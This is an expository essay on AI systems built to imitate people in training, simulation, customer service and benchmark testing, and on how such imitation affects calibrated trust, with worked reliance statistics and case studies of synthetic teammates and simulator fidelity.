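# AI built to imitate people, and when it erodes calibrated trust

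## What human imitation in AI is for, and what calibrated trust means

Designers build some artificial intelligence (AI) systems to behave like people. A medical school may want a program that complains of chest pain and answers a student's questions as a patient would. A company testing its customer-service software may want another program to play the customer. Purpose-built human imitation is human-like behavior that designers give a system because its job requires it.

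Imitation creates a problem for people who work with an AI system built this way, because they have to judge from the imitation what the system can really do. Researchers on automation were studying similar judgments long before chatbots existed. They call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so that people rely on the system where it is reliable and check it where it is not.

### Four uses and their operators

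AI is built to imitate people mainly for training, simulation, customer service and testing. Each use has its own operator, the person who runs, supervises or depends on the system in their work.

In training, the program is a practice partner. Medical schools have long paid people to act out illnesses so that students can practice, and an AI standardized patient is a program that takes over this role. *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at a university in Vietnam. Thirty-four students learned to take a medical history by questioning a program on a laptop, and 33 by questioning a trained human. Examiners who did not know which group a student came from later gave the groups average marks of 6.5 and 6.3 out of 10, a difference well within chance. The operators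 here are the students, who depend on the program for practice, and their supervising instructors. Other trainers use a synthetic teammate, a program that fills in for a missing human team member.

In simulation, the imitated people are the object of study. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Smallville, a sandbox world in which AI characters talk to one another. The characters run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The survey also covers simulators that reproduce how people search the web, including their queries and clicks. The operator is the researcher or analyst who runs the simulation and draws conclusions about real people from it.

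Customer service is the most commercial use. Lagonsin (2026), in *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform*, reports on a product from the company Voices that supplies recordings by professional voice talent for AI support agents. Clients clone the voices and use them on live support calls. An algorithm matches talent to client on 20 variables, and the recording scripts help the clones pronounce brand names correctly. The callers are the users, and the operator is the contact-center supervisor, who has to decide which calls the agent can handle and when a person should step in.

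Engineers can test an AI system by having a language model play its customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests. One of its simulated customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The script also describes Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent under test cannot see the script and has to find out what Davis wants by asking. It passes if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain both correct amounts. The first version had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, describes a later telecom domain in which the simulated customer has its own tools and the agent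 must explain how to use them. It also reports that some tasks in the benchmark are still unsolvable or have no single right outcome. The operator is the test engineer, who reads the scores and decides whether the agent is ready for real customers.

### Imitation the job needs, and human-likeness added to please

A rough test of whether a job requires a human feature is whether the job can still be done without it. A simulated patient that replied with a tidy list of its symptoms and their likely cause would be useless for practice, since drawing out that information is the skill the student is there to learn. Similarly, a simulated customer as patient and orderly as a chatbot would be too easy to serve, and *T1-Bench* (2026), another customer-service benchmark, constrains its simulated customer to avoid "assistant-like behaviors".

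A support agent that issues refunds by telephone needs an intelligible voice, but it does not need warmth, small talk, a first name or the word "I". Features like these make up human-likeness, which leads people to treat a system as a person, and companies have good commercial reasons to add it. *Personality over Precision* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that human-likeness makes customers more willing to accept a chatbot and forgive its errors. That forgiveness helps the vendor, but is less useful to the supervisor, who may rely on complaints to learn where the agent goes wrong. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that many participants treated as a human partner, concludes that human-like features raise engagement and trust but also foster misplaced trust.

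A single system can have some human-like features that are essential to its purpose and others that aren't. For example, a simulated patient's confusion about dates may be essential to the exercise, while its charm is not.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of calibrating trust to research on workplace automation, where the design problem was to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definitions. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when they face an uncertain outcome and have something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the autopilot engaged, accepting a recommendation or skipping a check.

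Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but leave it off because it takes too long to start, or doubt it but use it because there is no alternative. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures an attitude, while a log of accepted recommendations measures behavior.

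Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust is more trust than the capability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. They add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a support agent handles almost every change of address correctly but only half of its refund disputes. A supervisor's trust has poor resolution if it is the same for both tasks, even if it fits the agent's average performance. Lee and See also describe good trust as specific, meaning that it attaches to a particular function and changes as conditions change.

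Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the behavior that follows from bad calibration. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as a failure to monitor it. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

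Nobody can diagnose either fault from behavior alone. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that use or acceptance has to be set against evidence of how trustworthy the system is. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports on a June 2026 poll of 1,001 American adults, commissioned by Parloa, which sells customer-service AI agents. More than half admitted trying to get around a customer-service chatbot, and only 13.6 percent trusted an AI with complex requests. Avoiding the chatbots is disuse only if they could have solved the customers' problems; otherwise it is well-calibrated behavior.

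A system's perceived capability, meaning what people believe it can do, can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people give feedback to a program that located objects in pictures. Those who corrected its outlines by hand rated it less accurate than those who only marked each result right or wrong, and all groups thought it was getting worse over time. All groups thought another program, which identified the topic of a text, was getting better. Neither program's real accuracy changed. Tone can have a similar effect. Lee and See cite earlier work in which dominant people tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

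### Two ways to confuse the role with the system

With a system that imitates people, miscalibration can arise in two ways.

A person may mistake imitated competence for the real thing. An AI support agent with a calm, assured voice sounds just as calm when it quotes the wrong refund policy. An engineer can make a similar mistake in testing, by seeing the agent do well with simulated customers and concluding that it would do well with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) disputes this, arguing that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones.

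People may also mistake imitated limits for real ones. The character Mei Davis is scripted to write short, flat messages, but the model that Yao and colleagues used for the part, a version of GPT-4, could have written pages. Anyone who judged the model by the character would badly underrate it. A scripted error, which is a mistake or delay that a system produces by design to resemble a person, can mislead people in the same way.

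It is hard to avoid both confusions at once. Suppose an AI patient gives an instructor two different dates for the start of its symptoms. The words on the screen are the same whether the case author wanted a muddled patient or the program made an error. An instructor who mistakes an error for part of the script will overtrust the program, and one who makes the opposite mistake will undertrust it.

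An experiment on a simpler cue gives some idea of what happens when a system's manner doesn't match its ability. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. On some puzzles the confidence label fitted the advice, while on others it made wrong answers seem sure and right ones doubtful. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it misled.

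In this experiment, misleading confidence labels did more harm when they made right advice seem uncertain than when they made wrong advice seem certain. People who started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right advice labeled as uncertain, while people who started with the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up for wrong advice labeled as confident. The puzzles were hard, so most people started with a wrong answer, and a confidence label is much simpler than a human persona. Still, the result is a reason not to treat undertrust as less of a concern than overtrust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, though researchers have studied it less.

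### Why more trust is not in itself worse calibration

Experimenters commonly count two kinds of error. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One group of people sees them in a plain interface and another in a human-like one.

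| | Plain interface | Human-like interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.12 |

A correct decision means accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Users make 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions with the plain interface and 76 + 6 = 82 with the human-like one. The human-like interface increases acceptance but reduces correct decisions, so a company that tracked only acceptance would record it as a success.

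The last row comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the plain interface, H is 0.90 and F is 0.40, which gives 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. For the human-like one, H is 0.95 and F is 0.70, which gives 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12.

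Suppose each recommendation gives a person some impression of how sound it is, and right ones tend to seem sounder than wrong ones. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. People accept any recommendation that seems sounder than some cutoff. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide, and people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. Lowering the cutoff makes a person accept more of both kinds of advice but doesn't change d′.

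In the table, the human-like interface lowered people's cutoff for accepting advice and made right and wrong advice harder for them to tell apart. Only the second change made their decisions worse. If people had just lowered their cutoff until they accepted 76 right recommendations, with d′ still at 1.53, they would have accepted about 11 wrong ones instead of 14. This extra trust would have raised correct decisions slightly, to 85, because the system is usually right and people had been turning down some of its good advice.

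Someone who accepted 80 of the 100 recommendations at random would have an acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy, but would make only 68 correct decisions on average.

The totals of 84 and 82 also give both kinds of error equal weight. With the human-like interface, people accept four more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so it would be better wherever rejecting good advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting bad advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for workplace tests of AI use, defines over-reliance as a cutoff too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It also warns that a test which rewards people only for catching errors will teach them to suspect everything.

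People often need to accept more advice from AI than they do. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. In the formula, those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a strong bias toward rejecting advice. The hotel reviews are the extreme case, with the AI right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent. According to the researchers' model, those people would have done better by taking more advice, even if they got no better at judging it. An appealing human voice would therefore have helped them if it had persuaded them to do so.

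*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance on an AI can't be inferred when a person's first answer already agrees with the AI's. People might have given the same answer without the AI for many of the 72 "accepted" recommendations in the table. For this reason, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes over-reliance and under-reliance only from cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed.

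*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten counted it as appropriate reliance when a person was right, received correct advice and kept their answer, while another ten left such cases out, so percentages from the two groups are not comparable. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which matters because much of the research on human-likeness reports only such ratings. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, so the results are better evidence about novice users than about trained operators.

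Signal detection can also measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does using d′. This skill is easy to confuse with calibrated trust, but it is separate, because an operator can know for certain that a teammate is a program and still not know which of its statements to check.

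### Where opinions divide

Some designers and trainers want machines to copy people closely, including their mistakes and delays, because they think people must learn to deal with fallible partners. Others would copy only what the task requires and leave the rest obviously mechanical. A third group objects to machines passing for people at all, no matter how much realism it adds.

Part of this quarrel is about values, but much of it depends on five questions that experiments can address:

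1. Do people credit human-like robots and machine teammates with skills they lack?
2. Do people believe a human-like chatbot more when it is wrong, or do they only believe it more in general?
3. Does realistic practice build skill that carries over to the real task, or only confidence?
4. Do tests with simulated people predict results with real people?
5. Where human imitation has misled people, can disclosure and training put their trust right?

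## The case for copying people closely, mistakes included

People who train crews have the best reasons for wanting machines to copy human failings. A trainee learns a partner's habits along with the task. If a machine partner reads every message immediately, never forgets an altitude and never heads for the wrong place, the trainee has no reason to repeat an instruction, ask for confirmation or check the partner's work. Those precautions matter a great deal when the trainee later works with a tired person.

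In *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Myers (2016) argues that people who train with a partner that performs perfectly and without delay will expect perfection in the field. In Myers's view, a partner that succeeds and fails as people do, and takes as long as they do, prepares trainees for human failures. Franz's *Synthetic Teammate*, a description of the same project on a software supplier's website, says the program must "act like a human, not an intelligent agent", or the training will suffer.

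In *Using a Community of Intelligent Synthetic Entities to Support Operational Team Training*, Zachary, Santarelli and colleagues describe why the US Navy wanted such partners. Poor team skills contributed to more than 80 percent of 370 naval aviation mishaps caused by human error. These skills also fade quickly without practice, and deployed crews may lack both instructors and teammates to practice with.

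A perfect partner can also deprive trainees of practice. Schaafstal and Lyons point out in *Defining Simulated Team Members* that expert teammates rarely become overloaded, so a trainee who works with them rarely gets to step in and help. Their experiment used people as stand-ins for machine teammates. Three-person teams had to identify vehicles and aircraft entering a simulated demilitarized zone and attack only the hostile ones. In 18 teams, one trainee worked with two stand-ins, who were scripted to ask for help and commit "natural errors" that the researchers had seen real players make, such as attacking with a weapon that was out of ammunition. In the other 16 teams, three novices trained together. When the researchers later tested the trainees with different scripted partners, those who had trained with stand-ins showed better teamwork.

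This experiment is good evidence for planned mistakes but not quite for human ones, because the stand-ins kept creating chances to practice and the novices didn't. That could explain the whole difference. The experiment also shows how well a script can hide ability, since the people who had played the stand-ins scored about 25 percent higher than the best of the earlier teams when they later played to win.

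### How the synthetic pilot works

The Air Force laboratory went further and tried to build human limits into a program. Its synthetic pilot worked with a human navigator, who planned the route, and a human photographer, who worked the camera. The three flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets and communicated only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

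The laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a theory of how the mind works, written as a computer program). ACT-R stores facts in a memory and skills as if-then rules. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds of simulated human time to run. Fetching a fact takes additional time that depends on its activation, a number representing how readily it comes to mind. According to *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019), the finished pilot had 2,459 rules and 57,949 items in memory.

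The simulated pilot had five components. When the navigator wrote that the next waypoint was TKE and that it was a target, the language analysis component worked out the message's grammar and meaning word by word. The situation component added TKE to the pilot's picture of the aircraft, the route and the restrictions in force. The agent-environment component then shifted the pilot's simulated gaze and moved the mouse to set the new course. Meanwhile, the dialog management component kept track of obligations, such as unanswered questions. When the pilot needed to write something, the language generation component picked a ready-made message and filled in one or two blanks.

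Reading the chat was especially hard. *Large Declarative Memories in ACT-R* (Douglass, Ball and Rodgers) reports 1,700 different words in 5,500 messages from human crews, and *Improving the Reading Rate of Double-R-Language* (Freiman and Ball) gives examples of the spelling, such as "altitde" and "yougo". The solution is based on a theory of human reading. Each letter on the screen, and each run of three letters, raises the activation of the stored words that contain it, and the pilot retrieves the most active word. "Altitde" shares enough of these with "altitude" to retrieve it. A checking step then compares the retrieved word with the screen. In "yougo" it matches "you" and leaves "go" to be read next. If no stored word is close enough, the pilot treats the word as unknown.

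The pilot's timing comes from the same design. Most of the components have to take turns using the rules, so the pilot cannot read and fly at the same time. Its mouse movements follow Fitts's law, so, like a person, it takes longer to reach a target that is small or far away. To find a waypoint in an alphabetical list, it recalls the letters in groups that match the phrases of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the tune children learn the alphabet to.

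An early version read 96 words a minute, too slow to pass for a person, since adults read 200 to 300. Freiman and Ball sped it up partly by letting it take in short phrases such as "to go" at a glance.

The simulated pilot's delays and forgetting follow from its rules for memory and timing, not from a list of lapses. They still count as scripted errors because the designers wanted them, but the designers didn't specify when each one would occur.

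### The 2016 evaluation

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Myers, Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on the same experiment with 30 teams. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who played an expert pilot and followed a script to ask teammates for information at the right moments. Students filled the other roles. Each team flew five 40-minute missions, and the last had many more targets.

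Each team began a mission with 1,000 points and lost points for time in a state of alarm, time in a state of warning, missed waypoints and missed photographs. The average penalty per category was 179.0 points for teams with the synthetic pilot and 187.8 for all-human novice teams. If the two kinds of pilot were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = .286).

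Myers also scored the navigators and photographers separately, since they were the ones in training. Photographers did about equally well with either pilot. Navigators had similar penalties overall, but their penalty for missed waypoints was 904 with the synthetic pilot and 682 with a novice human, a difference that just misses the usual .05 significance threshold (p = .066). Their alarm penalty was lower with the synthetic pilot, at 1.4 compared with 78.1 with a novice human. They did best with the expert.

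| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (higher is better) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (higher is better) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets (higher is better) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Navigator's penalty (lower is better) | 250 | 236 | 141 |

The first three rows come from Cooke and colleagues and the last from Myers, who concludes that "training efficacy was maintained".

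### Why the evaluation does not show that training was as good

To show that two groups perform about equally, researchers would choose the largest loss they could accept and show that the true loss is almost certainly smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. The p-values allow a rough check. Over all four headings, teams with the synthetic pilot scored 35 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 31 points lower to 102 higher, so a large loss in team score is unlikely. But for the navigators' waypoint penalty, the interval runs from about 16 points better to 460 points worse. Ten teams per group are too few to rule out serious harm to the navigators' work, although one nearly significant result among so many comparisons could also be chance.

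Cooke and colleagues, however, found that the pilot flew worse than novice humans and that its teams processed targets less efficiently. Those teams' scores fell between the first mission and the last, and only the teams with an expert pilot improved, although a direct test found no significant difference between the groups' trends. In four missions the pilot stopped responding, even to clear and timely messages. The researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates, so the averages understate how much those breakdowns would have harmed a real training program. The pilot averaged 608 with human teammates, down from 889 before the experiment, when simple programs filled the other two seats.

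The crews also had to adapt to the pilot. The researchers gave them written instructions to use full sentences, put everything in one message and avoid misspellings, because the pilot would probably not recognize "haere" as "H-area". Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, add that the pilot could not understand ambiguous or cryptic messages, which sometimes made it malfunction. This undermines the argument for realism, because the designers wanted trainees to practice with human limits, but many of the limits trainees met were those of the language software.

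The biggest gap is that nobody tested transfer, which is whether skill gained in practice carries over to the real task. Practice scores measure how well a crew works with its current pilot. A transfer test would have paired the navigators and photographers with an unfamiliar human pilot after training, then compared them with people who had trained in all-human crews.

Without one, the success of the expert-pilot teams is also hard to interpret. These teams did best, and their pilot was much like the flawless partner Myers warns against. Cooke and colleagues think this suggests that an expert synthetic teammate could teach good coordination by example. But the navigators may just have relied on the expert's prompts, and might have struggled with a pilot who gave none.

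Demir and colleagues' findings support the premise that partners shape trainees. The synthetic pilot accounted for its own needs but did not anticipate its teammates', and its teams came to ask for information more than they offered it. If one member's habits spread to the rest of a crew, a machine's habits matter, including the unintended ones.

An earlier experiment in the project suggests that even a perfect copy of human behavior would not be enough. All 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a program. Those teams scored as well overall as the others, but Demir and colleagues found that they planned less and handled targets less efficiently. The deception may not have fully worked. Of the people told that the pilot was a program, 90 percent later said they had suspected a human, though the question was leading.

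### Telling a scripted error from a fault

Scripted errors have a cost even when they teach well, because they hide real ones. Suppose that 10 percent of a synthetic teammate's turns contain a scripted error and a separate 5 percent contain a real fault, and that the two look alike. In 200 turns an instructor sees 30 errors, of which 20 are scripted and 10 are faults. If *s* is the share of turns with a scripted error and *f* the share with a fault, the chance that an observed error is a fault is

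$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{f}{s+f}.$$

Here that is 5/15, or one in three. If the designers double the scripted errors to 20 percent, it falls to 5/25, or one in five, although the program is as reliable as before.

An instructor who attributes every error to the script will miss all ten faults, and one who counts every error as a fault will estimate the fault rate at 15 percent, three times the true figure. Examining a single error more closely may not help much. To raise the probability that it is a fault from one in three to 90 percent, the instructor needs a clue that is 18 times as likely to appear with a fault as with a scripted error. At the higher scripted rate, the clue has to be 36 times as likely. Scripted errors can also hide a decline. If the fault rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the error rate the instructor sees rises only from 15 to 20 percent.

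The synthetic pilot's silences show how alike normal operation and failure can look. In a chat log that Cooke presents, the pilot's teammates sent four messages in about two minutes, and the pilot, though working normally, wrote nothing until more than 100 seconds after the last. It was also silent in the four failed missions, and for the first few minutes its teammates could hardly have known that it had failed.

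Planned failures can also reduce trust without teaching people to handle them. In a later experiment that Cooke describes, an experimenter secretly played the synthetic pilot and failed to understand messages at set points. Crews overcame 64 percent of these failures, but their success rate fell over the ten missions, even as they got better at handling broken displays. Their trust in the pilot also fell. This was reasonable given how that pilot behaved, but it would be a mistake to judge the underlying technology by failures that were planned.

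Defenders of scripted errors reply that only the trainee must be unable to predict them. Schaafstal and Lyons want a teammate's behavior to be predictable to the designer of the exercise but not to the trainee. The software can log each scripted error as it happens and show it live to an instructor, and trainees can learn in a debriefing which errors the designers planned. The Navy trainer that Zachary and colleagues describe was to include data collection, replay and an automated review after each exercise.

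This is a good answer, but it has three requirements. The program has to record each intended error before making it, since an explanation produced afterward could pass off a fault as part of the act. The log also has to be nearly complete. If it catches 90 percent of the scripted errors in the first example, five out of six unmarked errors are faults, which is much better than one in three but still leaves some doubt. Finally, someone has to notice the unmarked errors, because the log lists only intended ones. This last requirement is a problem for the Navy's plan, which was meant to let crews practice without an instructor.

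A simulated pilot like the Air Force's, whose lapses come from a model of memory, needs a different kind of log. Because these lapses aren't scripted, the log must show what caused each one, such as a fact the pilot failed to retrieve. ACT-R can display its rules as they run, and the developers had a screen for this. A flight instructor would need the same information in plain words.

### What language models have changed

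The synthetic pilot took over a decade and millions of dollars to build. Myers estimates that even if replacing one in three crew members cut training costs by a third, recovering the money would probably take more than another decade. Myers also leaves open how much human detail such a teammate needs, since every addition makes it more complicated and expensive. Cooke, whose laboratory ran the experiments, later advised designers of machine teammates in general to "not replicate humans and their roles", but also asked "Exceptions?", and training is an obvious candidate for one.

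Large language models have made a first version of such a partner much easier to build. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) presents VirtLab, which lets people without much technical skill simulate a team by describing its members, tasks and surroundings in ordinary language. VirtLab has not been tested as a trainer. Training systems are appearing too, including the AI patient that medical students in Vietnam questioned on a laptop. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) uses AI to help write the exercises themselves, drawing on orders that scenario developers at the US Army's staff college wrote for its courses.

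However, realism that is easy to produce is not necessarily accurate. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which uses language models to simulate control-room crews, reports that such models stay in role and behave plausibly in ways that hand-written rules cannot easily match. But it notes that earlier studies judged the results by impression or on invented scenarios, without systematically comparing them with records of real accidents.

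The Air Force's pilot got its human limits from its architecture, and language was the hard part to build. A language model can read "altitde" without special machinery, but nothing in it ties its delays to the time a person needs to move a mouse or recall a number. A designer who wants a slow or forgetful partner has to tell the model to act that way, and the resulting lapses may sound human but come far too often or at moments when no real pilot would slip. A trainer would have to log the lapses and also check them against records of human crews.

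## The case for copying only what the task needs

Many designers and trainers would give a synthetic teammate a human detail only if the task depends on it, because each detail adds work. They argue that further realism wastes money and gives people false confidence in both the simulation and what they have learned from it.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real thing, and a simulation can be realistic in some ways but not in others. Suppose a medical student is questioning a simulated patient with chest pain. The pain starts when the patient climbs stairs and fades with rest, which suggests a heart problem. The patient mentions this only if the student asks what brings the pain on.

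A simulation has physical fidelity if it looks and sounds like the real thing, for example through a lifelike face or a hoarse voice. It has functional fidelity if it places similar demands on the person doing the task. The simulated patient has functional fidelity if it reveals the detail about the stairs in response to a good question but not a careless one.

Psychological fidelity concerns the student's reaction. StatPearls' *The How When Why of High Fidelity Simulation* (2023), an entry in an online medical reference, defines it as an emotional response like the one a real encounter would cause. *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* cites another definition, based on whether the trainee accepts the simulation as real. The difference matters for trust because a student can feel pressured by a frightened patient and still know that the patient is a program.

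A photorealistic talking head teaches little if it gives the student the detail about the stairs immediately. A text chat has almost no physical fidelity, but it can require the student to draw out that detail by asking questions.

In *Reconsidering Fidelity in Simulation-Based Training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) describe trying to rate simulators for fidelity while reviewing research on simulation in medical education. They could not agree with one another, or even with their own earlier ratings. One team member asked why colleagues had rated a plastic mannequin above dead animal tissue, which looks and behaves much more like human tissue. Another pointed out that the same mannequin head could be a poor copy for practicing one kind of tube insertion and a good copy for another.

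Hamstra and colleagues therefore proposed replacing "fidelity" with two terms. Physical resemblance covers how the simulator looks, sounds, feels and smells. Functional task alignment is how well the simulator's demands on the learner match those of the clinical task. To judge alignment, a designer has to name a task. The chest-pain program, for example, might be well aligned with taking a history but useless for learning to examine a chest.

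A simulator can align with a task even if it looks nothing like the real thing. Hamstra and colleagues describe a trainer made from a coffee cup and drinking straws that taught the skills for passing a thin scope up the urinary tract. Its designers first worked out which features of the real procedure mattered. They used a black dot for one anatomical landmark because learners needed to know only where it was. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of trainees using chicken breast to learn how to reach a blood vessel with ultrasound.

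Hamstra and colleagues accept that physical resemblance may be very important where a surgeon touches tissue. An experienced trainee in heart surgery may see no point in practicing on pig valves that feel wrong.

### The argument over flight simulators

Aviation trainers had this dispute earlier. In *It is not how much you have but how you use it*, Salas, Bowers and Rhodenizer (1998) blame three false assumptions for the misuse of flight simulators: that simulation is all you need, that more fidelity is better, and that a simulator is good if pilots like it.

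*A Simulating Discussion*, the Flight Safety Foundation's review of a 2011 book on aviation training, quotes the argument that designers fall back on imitating the real world because buyers are reluctant to pay for a study of what trainees need, or to wait for it. Evaluators then ask trainees whether they liked the simulator and treat their approval as evidence that the training works. Trainees tend to like realism, but according to Salas and colleagues, research shows no significant relation between trainees' reactions and how much they learn.

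*Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices* (Stewart, Johnson and Howse, 2008) describes a trainer for refueling B-52 bombers in the air that had a detailed cockpit, a good visual display and a moving platform. At first every pilot got a fixed five or seven sessions, and the practice carried over poorly to the aircraft. Robert Nullmeyer then had each student continue until they could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without a mistake. After that change, copilots training to become commanders needed 40 percent fewer flights to reach proficiency. The device hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that the method of teaching matters, but it doesn't show that a plainer trainer would have worked as well.

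Their findings on moving simulators bear more directly on realism. Experienced pilots prefer a simulator that moves and fly it better, but the motion does not seem to improve their flying in the real aircraft. An evaluator who only asked the pilots, or only measured their performance in the simulator, would wrongly conclude that motion improves the training.

Stewart and colleagues still want a lot of realism for some tasks. A pilot learning to work the switches needs only a cockpit mock-up, but one learning to handle emergencies has to diagnose the fault from what the aircraft does. That can justify a full simulator with accurate motion, warning lights and feedback through the controls. One Air Force helicopter course taught each skill on the simplest device that was adequate, then brought crews together in a full simulator. An hour in that simulator cost about $1,000, compared with $3,100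 in the aircraft.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Most of the useful research comes from cheap simulators, because expensive ones often can't record how well trainees perform. The popular idea that beginners need less realism than experts is also based more on theory than on experiments.

Cost is a weaker objection to realism in AI that imitates people than in flight simulators, because a few sentences of instructions can give a language model a stammer or a bad temper. But realism may still give learners false confidence. StatPearls cites research in which some students overestimated their abilities after realistic practice.

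### Naive realism

People keep asking for extra realism even though it helps so little. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, trace this preference to a mistake people make about their own eyesight. The brain samples only a little of a scene, fills in the rest and relies on assumptions that are sometimes wrong, yet seeing feels easy, accurate and complete. People unaware of these limits expect to absorb a realistic picture without effort, so they choose displays that they then read badly. Smallman and St. John call this misplaced faith naive realism.

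Some evidence for copying only what the task needs comes from tests of displays for the US Navy. People saw ships and aircraft either as realistic miniature 3-D icons or as abstract military symbols. They preferred the icons and expected to do better with them, but identified the symbols more successfully. The icons were harder to identify because real aircraft look alike, while designers make symbols easy to tell apart. A realistic picture can also make it hard to distinguish an aircraft's heading from its change in altitude. Two of the icons seemed to be flying in the same direction, although one was flying level to the southeast and the other was descending to the east.

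In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005), Smallman and St. John also tested how well people notice changes. Participants watched a map of 13 or 40 aircraft for threatening changes, with breaks for mental arithmetic. Those who had only the map correctly identified 34 percent of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26 percent after they tried the task, so they had probably overrated themselves at the start.

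*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) reports a follow-up experiment that compared a realistic aid with an unrealistic one. Each of the 35 participants used one of five displays to monitor about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute sessions. Each session contained about 36 significant changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude. Five times a session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

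| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map alone | Nothing | 60% of changes reported |
| Plain replay | A replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed | 60% reported |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed | Nearly 80% reported |
| Lasting markers | Triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong reports |
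| CHEX | A table of changes, linked to the map | 100% reported, with the fewest wrong reports |

After an interruption, people took an average of 10 seconds to report a change with CHEX, 23 with the map alone and 32 with plain replay. Watching the replay took time they could have spent looking at the current map. Yet they ran it 31 times in the first session, 34 in the second and 31 in the third.

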